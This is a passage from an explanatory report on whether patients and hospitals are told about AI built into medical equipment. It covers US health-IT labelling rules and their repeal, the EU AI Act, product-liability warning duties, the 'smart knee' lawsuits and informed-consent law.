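Much predictive software reaches clinicians through the electronic health record. A typical tool warns that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some of these tools are not legally medical devices, so the FDA never reviews their labelling. In January 2024 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), another part of the US health department, issued a rule called HTI-1 that partly filled this gap.

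ONC's certification of health-record software is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to the National Law Review. From January 2025, the HTI-1 rule required developers of certified software that offered a predictive tool to give users access to 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule, these included who built the tool and who paid for it, its intended use and patients, its training data, its known risks, how well it performed, and how the developer would maintain and monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

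That is about as much as any US rule has required developers to disclose about medical AI, but HTI-1 had large gaps. The duty applied only to tools supplied as part of certified health IT, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains. It did not cover a model in a CT scanner's reconstruction software or a tool that a hospital bought separately and connected itself. ONC also dropped a proposal to require certified health IT to show clearly when another company's source attributes were unavailable, according to Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*. A clinician could therefore find nothing about a third-party tool and not know whether the information existed.

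Healthcare Dive reported that developers had to make the information available to "a limited set of identified users". Patients were not among the intended readers, and HTI-1 did not require hospitals to tell patients when a predictive tool had flagged their records.

In December 2025 ONC proposed abolishing the source-attribute requirement as part of a deregulatory rule called HTI-5. It cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. Most public comments on this part of the proposal opposed it. In a letter to the agency about it, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the source attributes to a nutrition label.

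ONC finalised the rule in October 2026. It scaled back much of the rest of the proposal, removing 14 of its 60 certification criteria instead of the planned 34, but kept the plan for AI. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the final version removes both the source attributes and the risk-management duties for predictive tools. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by GAO, the federal audit office.

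ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while caring for patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for federal rules against discrimination. Nonalgorithmic accepts that few clinicians read the cards then, but replies, as some commenters did, that the real readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software. This seems right, since a committee has weeks to study training data before deciding whether to switch on a sepsis alert, while a nurse responding to one at night has no time. It is less clear whether committees used the cards much, since the requirement will have lasted only two years.

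ONC's point about the FDA also has a weakness, because many decision-support tools in health records fall outside FDA review. For these tools, the non-discrimination rule will be the main federal safeguard left. The health department estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule and doesn't separate out the cost of the source attributes.

After December, a hospital that wants this information will have to ask for it in the purchase contract, and ask again when the model changes. Large hospital groups can probably insist on getting it, but a small rural hospital buying a standard health-record system has much less bargaining power.

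### What European law requires

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, doesn't mention AI. It requires instructions for use that describe the device's purpose, performance and remaining risks in terms suited to the intended user. For implants and the highest-risk devices, the manufacturer must also publish a summary of safety and clinical performance, with a section for patients where relevant. Most imaging software is in neither group, so its manufacturers don't have to publish this summary. American patients can at least look for a 510(k) summary.

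Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI-enabled medical devices that need an independent body's assessment before sale, as most do. The provider (usually the manufacturer) must design the system so that deployers can interpret and properly use its output. A deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, which for a scanner or a triage program is normally the hospital.

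The provider must also supply instructions that describe the system's purpose, its accuracy, the conditions that could reduce that accuracy, and foreseeable risks. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover the system's performance for particular groups of patients and its training data. They must explain how people can oversee the system, what maintenance and updates it needs, and any planned changes that the provider had assessed at the start. Instructions this detailed would almost certainly reveal that the product contains AI.

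The list resembles the FDA's draft labelling advice, but it will be binding. It does not yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set a start date of August 2027 for them, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year. A month later it proposed moving medical devices into a part of the Act where Article 13 would no longer apply to them directly. It is therefore uncertain when, or in what form, manufacturers will have to give European hospitals the information on the list.

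Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires manufacturers to give information to hospitals, but not to patients. The Act deals separately with what people affected by AI must be told, and the hospital has to turn the manufacturer's technical instructions into information a patient can use.

### Who the manufacturer must warn

Product liability law in most US states also lets manufacturers of prescription drugs and devices warn doctors instead of patients. Under the learned intermediary rule, a manufacturer that adequately warns the doctor has generally met its duty to warn the patient. Courts consider the doctor better placed to pass the warning on because the doctor knows the patient's condition, chooses the treatment and can explain the risks that matter to that patient.

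Some states make exceptions to this rule. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), a case about a contraceptive implant, New Jersey's highest court held that a company advertising directly to patients may have to warn them too. Few patients choose a hospital's CT software based on advertising, so this exception would probably matter more for implants and home devices.

Embedded AI fits the reasoning behind the learned intermediary rule poorly. The doctor who orders a scan didn't choose the scanner's software and may not know about it, and the radiologist often never meets the patient. Warnings that the manufacturer sends with the equipment may go to a purchasing or engineering department and not reach either doctor.

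*Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical*, which the Washington Supreme Court decided in 2017, concerned that kind of division between doctor and hospital. In 2008 a surgeon removed Fred Taylor's prostate using the da Vinci surgical robot, which is controlled from a console. It was the surgeon's first unsupervised robotic operation, after two supervised ones. Taylor was obese and had previously had abdominal surgery, and the manufacturer had advised surgeons new to the robot to avoid such patients. The surgeon ran into difficulties and switched to open surgery. Taylor suffered serious complications, including a rectal tear, and died about four years later.

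His widow sued Intuitive, arguing among other things that it had failed to warn the hospital. Intuitive replied that it had warned the surgeon and that this was enough under the learned intermediary rule. The trial judge didn't tell the jury that the company had a duty to warn the hospital, and the jury found for Intuitive.

The Washington Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It held that under the state's product liability statute, Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital that bought the robot, and that warning the surgeon did not fulfill that duty. The hospital owned the robot and decided which surgeons were qualified to use it, so it needed to know the dangers in order to set sensible training requirements.

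The same argument would apply naturally to a navigation system or a triage program. A hospital decides who may use it, which settings to choose and when to install an update, and a warning given to one surgeon doesn't help the hospital make those decisions. But *Taylor* binds only courts in Washington, did not involve AI, and left the learned intermediary rule in place for patients. The duty is also to warn of dangers, so a manufacturer that adequately described the risk of a wrong instrument position might satisfy it without saying that the software used machine learning.

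### Reasons for saying little

Loganathan and colleagues report that many manufacturers withhold details of their algorithms on grounds of intellectual property. The concern is reasonable for some information. A company may have spent years obtaining scans from particular hospitals, and a competitor would like to know which ones. But the FDA asks in its draft only for a "high level description" of the model's methods and architecture, which would not let anyone copy it. Test results for older patients might embarrass a company without revealing how the product works. Trade secrecy also doesn't justify hiding that a product uses AI, particularly when the company advertises it.

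Frequent updates are a more practical difficulty. A printed accuracy figure can go out of date when the manufacturer retrains the model, and a patient leaflet or consent form is harder to replace than a web page. The FDA's pre-authorised change plans may make updates more frequent, but the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that such a plan includes labelling or certain notification requirements for the changes. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) also advises companies to specify, validate and communicate the changes up front. So a company using one of these plans already has to work out how to describe its updates to users.

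The objection also applies less to facts that updates rarely change. Accuracy may change with every version, but a scanner that uses AI to form images will generally still do so after an update. The manufacturer could state its use of AI once in the instructions and keep the accuracy figures online, with a version number and date.

The label "AI" may also be uninformative. Applying it to both noise-reduction software and a surgical navigation system would reveal little about the risks of either. Some readers might take it as a warning and others as a sign of quality. ONC's observation that clinicians rarely opened information far more detailed than this label gives the concern some support.

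The most useful disclosure describes what the AI does. "This scanner uses AI to reduce noise in the image" is short and fairly clear, and from it, a radiologist can know what to suspect if a picture looks odd. Even a label stating only that a product uses AI helps hospitals identify which products to ask about. A buyer who learns from the manual that a scanner contains a model can request the test results and ask who will announce the next update.

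## Who chooses the equipment, and what the consent form says about it

The people who read a manufacturer's instructions usually read them when the hospital buys or installs a machine, and few of these people speak to patients. The doctor who explains a scan or an operation may have had no part in choosing the equipment.

### How hospitals buy equipment

A large hospital typically chooses a CT scanner through a committee of radiologists, radiographers, medical physicists (who check image quality and radiation dose) and staff from finance and IT. The committee compares offers from a few manufacturers, and the hospital keeps the machine for about ten years. The family doctors and surgeons who refer patients for scans rarely take part.

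Most US hospitals belong to a group purchasing organisation, which has often already negotiated prices with manufacturers on behalf of many hospitals. A member can usually buy elsewhere but loses the discount, so the contract narrows the choice of equipment before anyone at the hospital has thought about software.

AI tends to come with the machine or as an option on the order. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* (Kumar and Blaivas, 2026) reports that every major maker of full-size ultrasound machines offers software that measures a fetus automatically, and that every major vendor offers automated heart measurements. A maternity unit replacing its machines will therefore be offered AI whichever major maker it picks, and could easily end up with it without discussing whether it wanted it. The software affects what parents are told. Kumar and Blaivas note that automated measurements can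 slightly overestimate a baby's weight and become less reliable in the last three months of pregnancy.

Hospitals buy standalone programs, such as the one that reorders a radiologist's queue, separately from the scanner. Some buy a platform, which lets them switch on programs from several companies under a single contract. The radiology and IT departments normally handle this between them.

Surgeons have far more influence over implants and instruments. Hospital buyers call these products "physician preference items" because a surgeon who trained on one company's artificial knee tends to keep wanting it. A value analysis committee, made up of clinicians and supply managers, may limit surgeons to a few suppliers in return for a better price, or refuse a product that costs too much. Cost is an obstacle for "smart" implants, which contain electronics that record or transmit data. They are more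 expensive than standard implants, according to *Total Joints*, an article from AORN, the US association of operating-room nurses.

### The company representative

Even a surgeon who chose the brand may not know the product in detail. Device companies send sales representatives into operating rooms to advise on their products. KFF Health News investigated this practice in 2021 in *Injuries Mount as Sales Reps for Device Makers Cozy Up to Surgeons*. James Kang, who chaired orthopaedic surgery at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, said surgeons often rely on representatives because knowing every product's details is "usually burdensome and difficult". At least 250 companies sold surgical hardware at the time. Representatives, who do not need medical training or credentials, may also carry the equipment into the operating room, make sure it is sterile and track the stock.

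One lawsuit in the investigation concerns an operation in Houston in May 2018. Cristina Martinez was under anaesthetic, with her spine already destabilised, when her surgeon found that the kit contained no implant shorter than 50 millimetres. He used one larger than he wanted, and four days later he replaced it with a 40-millimetre version. Martinez says the second operation damaged a nerve. The surgeon, the manufacturer and the representatives all denied wrongdoing. The surgeon argued in his court filing that it was "appropriate" to rely on the representatives and hospital staff to tell him whether everything he needed was there.

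The Martinez case didn't involve AI, but a surgeon who depends on other people to know which sizes are in the box probably also depends on them to know what software is in a navigation system. A representative is a reasonable person to ask, at least about the company's own product, though she is there partly to sell it and has no duty to talk to the patient.

Representatives say they make operations safer, and many surgeons like having them there. Adriane Fugh-Berman, a pharmacologist at Georgetown University, called reliance on them "appalling" and said hospitals should train their own staff to do the work. KFF Health News drew heavily on lawsuits, which can't show how often things go wrong, but it also found that companies paid orthopaedic surgeons and neurosurgeons about $511 million in consulting fees between 2013 and 2019. Some surgeons know a product well because they work for its maker,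 as the surgeon in the two TruDi lawsuits did.

### Who talks to the patient

A surgeon usually discusses an operation with the patient in clinic, days or weeks beforehand, and in a teaching hospital a trainee may go through the consent form with the patient. The clinician and the patient may not yet know which equipment will be in the room. A hospital with two navigation systems may assign them on the morning of surgery, and the software could be updated between the clinic visit and the operation.

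The doctor who orders a scan explains why the patient needs it, but is not there when a radiographer, or a sonographer for ultrasound, carries it out. The radiologist may read the images in another building or, for scans taken at night, in another city. She is the person most likely to know that software has marked a nodule or moved a scan up the queue, but she seldom has a chance to tell the patient.

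The software can still change that patient's care. Kumar and Blaivas describe a study of 649 thyroid nodules at Duke University that compared radiologists, an AI program called Koios DS Thyroid, and the two combined. The combination recommended 17% fewer needle biopsies without missing more of the nodules that mattered. A patient who avoids a biopsy this way will probably hear the result from her family doctor, who has a report signed by a radiologist and may not know that a program contributed to it.

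Some doctors both meet the patient and interpret the images. An emergency physician with a handheld ultrasound probe scans the patient, watches the AI's guidance on the screen and interprets the picture at the bedside, so she could mention the software in a sentence. Radiologists who carry out biopsies also meet their patients. The two roles are therefore separate mainly in routine scans, which make up most scans.

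### What clinicians and hospitals know

The AMA surveyed physicians in January and February 2026 and counted 81% of them as using AI professionally. That figure includes 9 percentage points, or about one in nine of the AI users, who were unsure which of the uses applied to them. The trade site TechTarget reports 72% for the same survey, which matches the total without this group. The survey had 1,692 respondents and participation was voluntary, according to The ASCO Post's *AMA Survey Finds Rapid Growth in Physician AI Adoption*. Doctors interested in AI may therefore have been more likely to respond.

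Physicians reported an average of 2.3 uses of AI, up from 1.1 in 2023. The most common were documenting care and summarising medical research, according to Fierce Healthcare. Doctors open tools like these themselves, so they know they are using them. The survey is much less reliable for embedded AI, because physicians can only report what they have noticed. A cardiologist whose alerts have passed through Medtronic's filter could honestly answer that he uses no AI.

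Hospitals know more about the predictive models in their health records than about the models in their machines. ONC, the federal health IT office, reported that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in their records in 2024, up from 66% the year before. According to a 2025 paper in *Health Affairs* based on 2023 survey data, 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Most had obtained models from the company that supplied their health-record system. Hospitals with more money, and those that built their own models, were more likely to have tested them.

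Neither survey covers the neural network in an MRI scanner. To find that, a hospital would need an AI inventory, a record of which of its products contain AI, which versions they are and where staff use them. National figures on how many hospitals have a complete inventory are hard to find. Federal agencies must publish lists of their AI uses, and the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a very large hospital system, listed more than 200 for 2024. An ordinary hospital has an equipment register that engineers use to schedule maintenance. It typically lists a scanner's make, model, serial number and last service date, but not whether the scanner uses AI.

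### A consent form, line by line

The consent form could in principle make up for some of this, since staff prepare it in advance and every surgical patient sees one. The Department of Health in England published a model form for adults, Consent Form 1, that many NHS hospitals have adapted. The table lists its main fields, with examples of what a surgeon might write for a knee replacement.

| Line on the form | Typical entry | Could the equipment appear here? |
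|---|---|---|
| Name of the procedure, with a brief explanation | Left total knee replacement | Yes, if surgeons treat it as part of the procedure's name |
| Intended benefits | Less pain, easier walking | Only if the device has a benefit of its own |
| Serious or frequent risks | Infection, blood clots, stiffness, loosening | Yes, if the device adds a risk |
| Extra procedures that may become necessary | Blood transfusion | Rarely |
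| Discussion of alternatives, including no treatment | Physiotherapy, injections | Yes, but surgeons usually list other treatments, not other implants |
| Leaflet given to the patient | The hospital's knee replacement leaflet | Yes, and there is room for detail |
| Type of anaesthesia | Spinal | No |
| Patient's statement and signature | Agreement to the procedure described | Only through the description above |

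A surgeon could write "with AI-assisted navigation" after the procedure's name, but the form has no line to remind her to. In the patient's statement, the patient acknowledges that the hospital cannot guarantee who will perform the procedure, only that the person will have appropriate experience. The statement has no equivalent for equipment, although the hospital may be just as unsure on the day of the consultation which machine it will use.

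American forms vary more, but the minimum is similar. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that sets conditions for hospitals treating Medicare patients, expects a surgical form to name the hospital, the specific procedure and the responsible practitioner. The form must also state that someone explained the benefits, material risks and alternatives, and include the patient's signature with the date and time. But in a 2000 study in *Archives of Surgery*, researchers collected 540 forms from 157 US hospitals and found that only about a quarter covered the nature of the procedure, its risks, its benefits and the alternatives. Those forms are old now, but they suggest that a line about AI would be added to a document that often leaves out basic information.

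Equipment appears on the consent form when the procedure is named after it. Surgeons distinguish robotic removal of the prostate from open removal, and the British Association of Urological Surgeons has a separate patient leaflet for the robotic operation. A patient who signs the form for it knows that a robot will be used, but may not learn its make or whether its software includes a trained model. Adding AI to a navigation system usually doesn't change the operation's name, so the wording on the form doesn't change either.

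Patients also cannot always tell from a procedure's name that it involves a device. Surgeons treated many women for incontinence by implanting a strip of synthetic mesh, in an operation whose common name refers to "tape". The Cumberlege review, a British government-commissioned inquiry that reported in 2020, heard from women who had not realised they had mesh inside them, some of whom had serious complications. The mesh contained no software, but these cases show that a patient can agree to a correctly named operation without understanding what the surgeon will implant.

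Some American forms do mention the device company when they ask the patient to accept that observers or manufacturers' representatives may be in the operating room. Under the AMA's ethics code, physicians should make sure that the patient knows about a representative's involvement and agrees to it. A patient may therefore learn that a salesperson will attend her operation, but not which product that person sells.

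A CT scan with contrast dye usually involves a shorter form. Staff ask about allergies, kidney disease, asthma and possible pregnancy, and the patient signs to confirm that she knows the dye can cause a reaction. Before an MRI scan, staff mostly ask about objects in the patient's body. Standard screening forms have tick-boxes for pacemakers, joint replacements, electronic implants and many other items, because the magnet can heat, move or damage them. So hospitals rely on patients, at least as a first check, to know which devices they have in their bodies.

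Where hospitals have started using wording about AI with patients, it seems mostly to concern AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. A practical reason is that several US states, including California, generally require everyone's permission to record a private conversation, so clinics there have to ask. Scanners that use AI to remove noise from their images don't record conversations, and wording about them appears to be much rarer.

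### The "smart knee" lawsuits

*‘Smart’ Implants Are Driving Up Health Costs*, a KFF Health News story (Tahir and Norman, 2026), reports that two patients are suing because, they allege, they learned they had received "smart" joints only after waking from knee replacement surgery. One of them, Steve Russak, a 70-year-old from Santa Rosa Valley, California, had his operation in 2025.

Russak's implant is a Persona IQ, an artificial knee with a lithium-ion battery, sensors and a transmitter. Zimmer Biomet distributes it. Canary Medical helped develop it and is the legal manufacturer of the electronic part. That part is an extra stem on the lower half of the joint, according to Zimmer Biomet's patient brochure, *A Smarter Way to Regain Mobility*. It measures the knee's range of motion during walking, steps, stride length, distance, speed and cadence, but not the patient's location. A base station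 in the patient's home sends the readings each night to the mymobility app, where the patient and the surgical team can see them.

The Persona IQ is a sensor device, but the company's material does not establish that it is AI-enabled. The mymobility app's WalkAI feature compares a patient's recovery with that of similar patients and predicts walking speed 90 days after surgery. The brochure doesn't say whether WalkAI uses readings from the implant. According to a Zimmer Biomet leaflet, Canary also has software that lets clinicians compare a patient's progress with recovery curves for a larger population, but such a comparison does not need machine learning.

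Russak says he found out from a Zimmer Biomet text message that was waiting when he woke from surgery. The company sent four more over the next few days, asking him to use an app he had never heard of. Then a company representative phoned to offer help setting up accessories. "What? I don't know what you're talking about," Russak recalls replying. In one of the texts, the company told him he had not yet activated his mymobility account. According to the brochure, the care team enrolls a patient in mymobility after the patient and doctor have chosen the implant together, so someone had presumably enrolled him.

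Russak is suing his doctor, Zimmer Biomet and Canary over what he calls an "unauthorized implantation". According to his lawsuit, Zimmer's own patient materials meant that he should have had the chance to opt out of data collection or to decline the knee, and he had neither. The brochure gives this some support, since it tells patients that they can "simply opt out" of data collection and presents the Persona IQ as something to discuss with a doctor beforehand, but it cannot show what Russak's doctor told him. The complaint, excerpted in MATR's *He got a ‘smart knee’ replacement* (2026), alleges that the doctor said he had not told earlier patients about the implant's electronics, wireless transmission or data collection either. If that is true, the omission was his usual practice.

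Russak has not set the device up to transmit, partly to protect his privacy. He says it has caused him trouble anyway, because compatibility problems recently prevented him from having an MRI scan. The brochure describes the implant as "MR Conditional", which means a patient can be scanned safely under specified conditions. The brochure could therefore be accurate even if a hospital turned him away, for instance because its scanner or the planned scan did not meet those conditions.

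The defendants have said little about what happened before the operation. According to The Gilmer Mirror, Zimmer Biomet and Canary deny "each and every allegation". Among other defences, they argue that any damages are someone else's fault, and Zimmer adds that the causes were "not reasonably foreseeable". The doctor had not responded to the complaint in court by late November 2026, and neither he nor his lawyer answered the reporter's requests for comment. Russak has dropped his claims of fraud and breach of fiduciary duty against the doctor but is still suing on other grounds, including lack of informed consent. The next hearing was due in December.

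Zimmer's spokesperson, Troy Kirkpatrick, would not discuss lawsuits but said that recovery data are transmitted only if the patient authorises it when setting up an account. That addresses part of the privacy complaint but not the complaint about the implant, because a patient who never opens the app still has a battery and a transmitter in his leg. Kirkpatrick also said that nearly 90% of surveyed patients with Zimmer joint replacements would choose a device with remote monitoring again. Most people may well be happy with such a device, but that doesn't show that they were given a choice before surgery.

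The electronics in a smart knee matter to the patient's later care, although Russak's surgeon might reply that the operation was the one his patient had agreed to. "Total knee replacement" correctly describes the operation, and the artificial joint itself belongs to the same Persona range that Zimmer sells without sensors. On this view the electronics are an accessory that does nothing until the patient turns it on. But according to the brochure, patients should tell health professionals about the smart implant before *any* medical procedure, because treatments that pass electrical current through the body could damage its sensor. A patient who thinks he has an ordinary knee can't give that warning, and on an MRI screening form he would tick "joint replacement" and leave "electronic implant" blank.

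Some patients might also decline because the benefits are uncertain. Zimmer's web page for patients, *The first knee to monitor your recovery*, promotes the implant as a way for the care team to check progress and adjust treatment. In the small print, the company adds that clinicians are not meant to base decisions on the motion data, and that nobody has yet shown the data benefit patients. Sanket Dhruva, a cardiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, who studies digital health, told KFF Health News that remote monitoring has great potential but needs more rigorous evidence that it helps patients recover.

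Doctors can charge Medicare and private insurers for reviewing data from such devices. Nobody appears to have done so in Russak's case. Medicare paid for his operation and the implant but has received no claims for remote monitoring (Tahir, 2026, *Health Tech Is Pushing Data-Collecting “Smart” Implants That Raise Cost of Care*). Still, a surgeon who can earn money from monitoring has a financial interest in which knee the patient gets. Zimmer also runs training days on the implant, where paid company consultants teach surgeons how to "scale a data-driven total knee arthroplasty practice" (Zimmer Biomet, *Persona IQ Symposium*).

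Other patients have made the choice knowingly. UChicago Medicine's *‘Smart' knee replacement tracks patient progress, data to boost recovery* describes Gamero, a 73-year-old woman whose surgeon recommended a high-tech implant. She chose the Persona IQ, one of many implants the hospital offers. The article is promotional, but it suggests that the conversation Russak says he never had is feasible.

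The same conversation would be harder to have about most embedded AI. The Persona IQ has its own name, a patient brochure and a helpline, and its app is available only if a doctor orders it for a particular patient, so the surgeon has several chances to notice that this knee is different. A radiographer may have had no chance to notice that last year's update added a noise-reduction model to a CT scanner.

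## Whether consent law already requires doctors to mention AI

Under consent law in the United States and the United Kingdom, a doctor must mention AI only if it counts as material information. The law has no general rule about equipment; judges developed it case by case, mostly in disputes over risks that a surgeon had failed to mention. A patient who sues must also show that the doctor's silence made a difference, which is usually harder than showing that the information was material.

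### The tests of materiality

About half of US states use the professional standard, under which a doctor must disclose what a reasonable doctor would disclose in the same circumstances. The Kansas Supreme Court set it out in *Natanson v. Kline* (1960). A patient generally needs another doctor to testify that the profession would have disclosed the information, and few doctors could say that about the AI in a scanner. Cohen points out that the standard also works badly for new technology, because doctors have not yet formed a custom. He would compare AI with older tools, and his impression is that few doctors tell patients about the computerised decision aids they consult. *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* gives automatic electrocardiogram readers as another example of software that affects treatment but that doctors rarely discuss with patients.

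The other states use the reasonable-patient standard from *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). Jerry Canterbury had an operation for back pain, fell from his hospital bed the next day, and then lost movement from the waist down. His surgeon had not warned him of a roughly 1% risk of paralysis. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, held that a risk is material when a reasonable person in the patient's position "would be likely to attach significance" to it in deciding whether to go ahead. It ordered a new trial, which Canterbury lost.

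The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, who was small and had diabetes, faced a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not mention the risk, partly because she thought that women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean. This happened, and the boy was born with cerebral palsy. The court held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably find it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

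Cohen imagines a man who refuses to let AI guide his cancer treatment because his brother died in an assembly-line accident involving AI. An American court would probably ask whether a reasonable patient would share his concern. In Britain, the second half of the *Montgomery* test would give a surgeon who knew about the brother good reason to mention the software, whatever other patients thought.

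*Montgomery* also requires doctors to discuss reasonable "alternative or variant treatments". A patient could argue that sinus surgery with the AI switched off is a variant of the same operation. But in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the same court left doctors to decide, using their professional judgement, which alternatives are reasonable. A surgeon who thought it unsafe to operate without the software would therefore not have to offer surgery without it.

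Neither test requires doctors to tell patients everything they would find interesting. American courts usually focus on the risks and benefits of the treatment and its alternatives. In *Rymer v. Bernstein*, a New York case about a bunion operation the patient said she had not agreed to, the court described the doctor's duty as disclosing alternatives and "reasonably foreseeable risks". A patient who sues over undisclosed AI is therefore best off arguing that it posed a risk.

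That is easier if the software works less well for people like her. Cohen gives the example of a system that recommends breast-cancer treatment from mammograms but was trained on data from too few African-American women, whose breast density tends to differ. For a Black patient, the system's lower accuracy resembles an ordinary medical risk. Cohen sees some role for disclosure here but doubts that consent law can solve the problem of bias. The doctor may also have no figures for the patient's group.

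### A sinus operation, element by element

To win damages for lack of informed consent, a US patient generally has to prove four things:

- Duty: the doctor had to obtain informed consent to this procedure.
- Material non-disclosure: the doctor left out something that the state's standard required.
- Causation: the patient would have refused, or chosen differently, if told. Most states ask what a reasonable patient would have done, because anyone who has been hurt may sincerely believe that she would have said no.
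- Injury: the undisclosed risk came about and harmed the patient.

An exception, such as an emergency, can still defeat the claim.

Suppose a man with chronic sinusitis agrees to an operation to open his sinuses. The consent form lists bleeding, infection, injury to the eye and a leak of spinal fluid. Nobody tells him the surgeon will follow a path that a machine-learning model draws on a screen. The path runs too close to the base of the skull, an instrument goes through the bone, and he needs a second operation to stop a leak of spinal fluid.

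Duty is easy to establish for surgery, since every state requires consent to it, but would be harder to establish for a scan. Pennsylvania's consent statute, *40 Pa. Stat. § 1303.504*, covers surgery, radiation or chemotherapy, blood transfusion, inserting a surgical device, and experimental drugs and devices. MRI scans are not on the list, and CT scans probably aren't either, because "radiation" appears beside chemotherapy and seems to mean treatment.

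It is doubtful that the man could prove material non-disclosure. The form listed a spinal fluid leak, so he knew about the harm he later suffered. He could argue that the AI made a leak more likely, but he would need figures that hardly exist. The injury reports about the TruDi navigation system, for example, don't show how many operations went well. He could instead argue that a reasonable patient would want to know about the AI regardless of its effect on the risk. In a state that uses the professional standard, he would need a surgeon to testify that colleagues normally mention it. It would also be hard to blame his own surgeon for not mentioning the AI if the surgeon had no reason to know that the software used machine learning.

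The claim is weakest on causation. The surgeon would say that navigation exists to prevent this injury, and that the man's other choices were surgery without it or more months of nasal sprays. A reasonable patient who heard that AI would help the surgeon steer might well agree to the operation, and even feel reassured. Montgomery had a stronger argument because a caesarean would have avoided the danger, and the court accepted that she would have asked for one. The patients suing over the Persona IQ "smart" knee also have an easier argument, because they could have had a knee from the same range without electronics.

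Some courts would make causation easier for him to prove. In Pennsylvania, a patient has to prove only that the information would have been "a substantial factor" in the decision, which may be easier than proving that he would have refused. In *Chester v Afshar* (2004), Britain's highest court let a woman recover damages because her surgeon had not warned her of a small risk, even though she might have had the same operation later. Under that ruling, the man could argue that he would have postponed surgery to ask another surgeon about the software.

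The patient has certainly been injured, but he must also connect the injury to the AI. That would be difficult, as it is in the TruDi lawsuits, because the surgeon's hand may have slipped.

If the patient could prove that the model drew a dangerous path, he would have better claims than lack of consent. He could sue the manufacturer over a defective product, or the surgeon for following the path carelessly, and neither claim would require him to show that he would have refused the operation. Mealey's *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (2026) describes a pending Texas case over AI-guided surgical tools as a suit for strict product liability and negligence.

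### The cases Cohen borrows from

Ordinary consent cases, which concern undisclosed risks, are little help with AI, so Cohen looks at three less common kinds of dispute. These involve a doctor's inexperience, a substitute surgeon, or a doctor's financial interests.

In *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996), a woman became quadriplegic after surgery on a brain aneurysm. She had asked her surgeon about his experience, and he said he had done comparable operations "dozens" of times, when he had operated only on easier aneurysms. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a reasonable patient would have considered his inexperience material. By analogy, a doctor who can do a specialist's job only with AI might have to say so. But most courts have refused to treat a doctor's experience as part of informed consent, reasoning that only information about the procedure itself is material.

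Cases about who performs an operation seem to offer a stronger basis for requiring doctors to mention AI. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a man who needed surgery for kidney stones asked for Dr Pirozzi, whose name was on the consent form. Two of Pirozzi's colleagues operated while he was off duty. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that the patient could sue all three. In *Hurley v. Kirk* (2017), Oklahoma's highest court required a surgeon to obtain consent before letting a non-doctor perform significant parts of an operation. If a court thought of AI as another member of the team, it might also require consent before software performs significant parts.

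This analogy has an advantage for patients because some courts treat unauthorised substitution as battery, the legal wrong of touching someone without permission. In *Grabowski v. Quigley* (1996), a Pennsylvania appeals court let a patient sue for battery after another surgeon began the back operation while the one the patient had agreed to was still absent. A battery claim doesn't require proof that an undisclosed risk came about, and even a harmless touching can bring nominal damages. The man in the sinus example would avoid his hardest problems by suing for battery, but a court would probably not let him, because his surgeon held the instrument throughout and did the operation named on the form.

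The leading case on doctors' financial interests is *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), in which a doctor removed a patient's spleen without saying that he intended to develop a cell line from it. The California Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose personal interests that may affect their medical judgement. Cohen finds the comparison with AI strained because a financial interest gives the doctor a reason to act against the patient's welfare, while hospitals normally adopt AI to improve care. The comparison would fit better if a hospital had installed a system that recommended cheaper but less effective treatment.

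Cohen thinks a court would more naturally compare AI to the other things that inform a doctor's advice. A doctor may rely on half-remembered lectures, a recent journal article and her last thirty patients, and nobody expects her to describe them. One objection is that doctors can't explain how some models reach their answers, so using one is like consulting a Magic 8-Ball, a fortune-telling toy, and a reasonable patient would certainly want to know about that. Cohen replies that a doctor needs a sound reason to trust the software, such as a regulator's review or trial results, but doesn't need to understand how it works. He compares this to aspirin, which doctors prescribed without knowing how it worked because they had good evidence that it did.

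He concludes that doctors who don't mention AI will not usually breach existing law. He says the argument for disclosure is stronger when the AI largely makes the decision, when it serves some aim other than the patient's health, when the doctor has no good reason to trust it, or when the procedure is surgery.

Cohen also makes an exception for lies. If a patient asks whether the doctor relied on AI and the doctor falsely says no, the patient may have a good claim if she can prove the other elements. Some cases about doctors who exaggerated their experience support this view, but courts disagree on that issue too. In *Duttry v. Patterson* (2001), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court rejected a consent claim from a patient who had asked about her surgeon's experience and got a misleading answer. The state's statute now makes doctors liable for knowingly misrepresenting their credentials, training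 or experience, but it doesn't mention equipment.

The exception will not help many patients when the AI is embedded in equipment. Few will think to ask about it, and a surgeon may answer "no" without knowing the equipment uses AI.

### Cases about equipment

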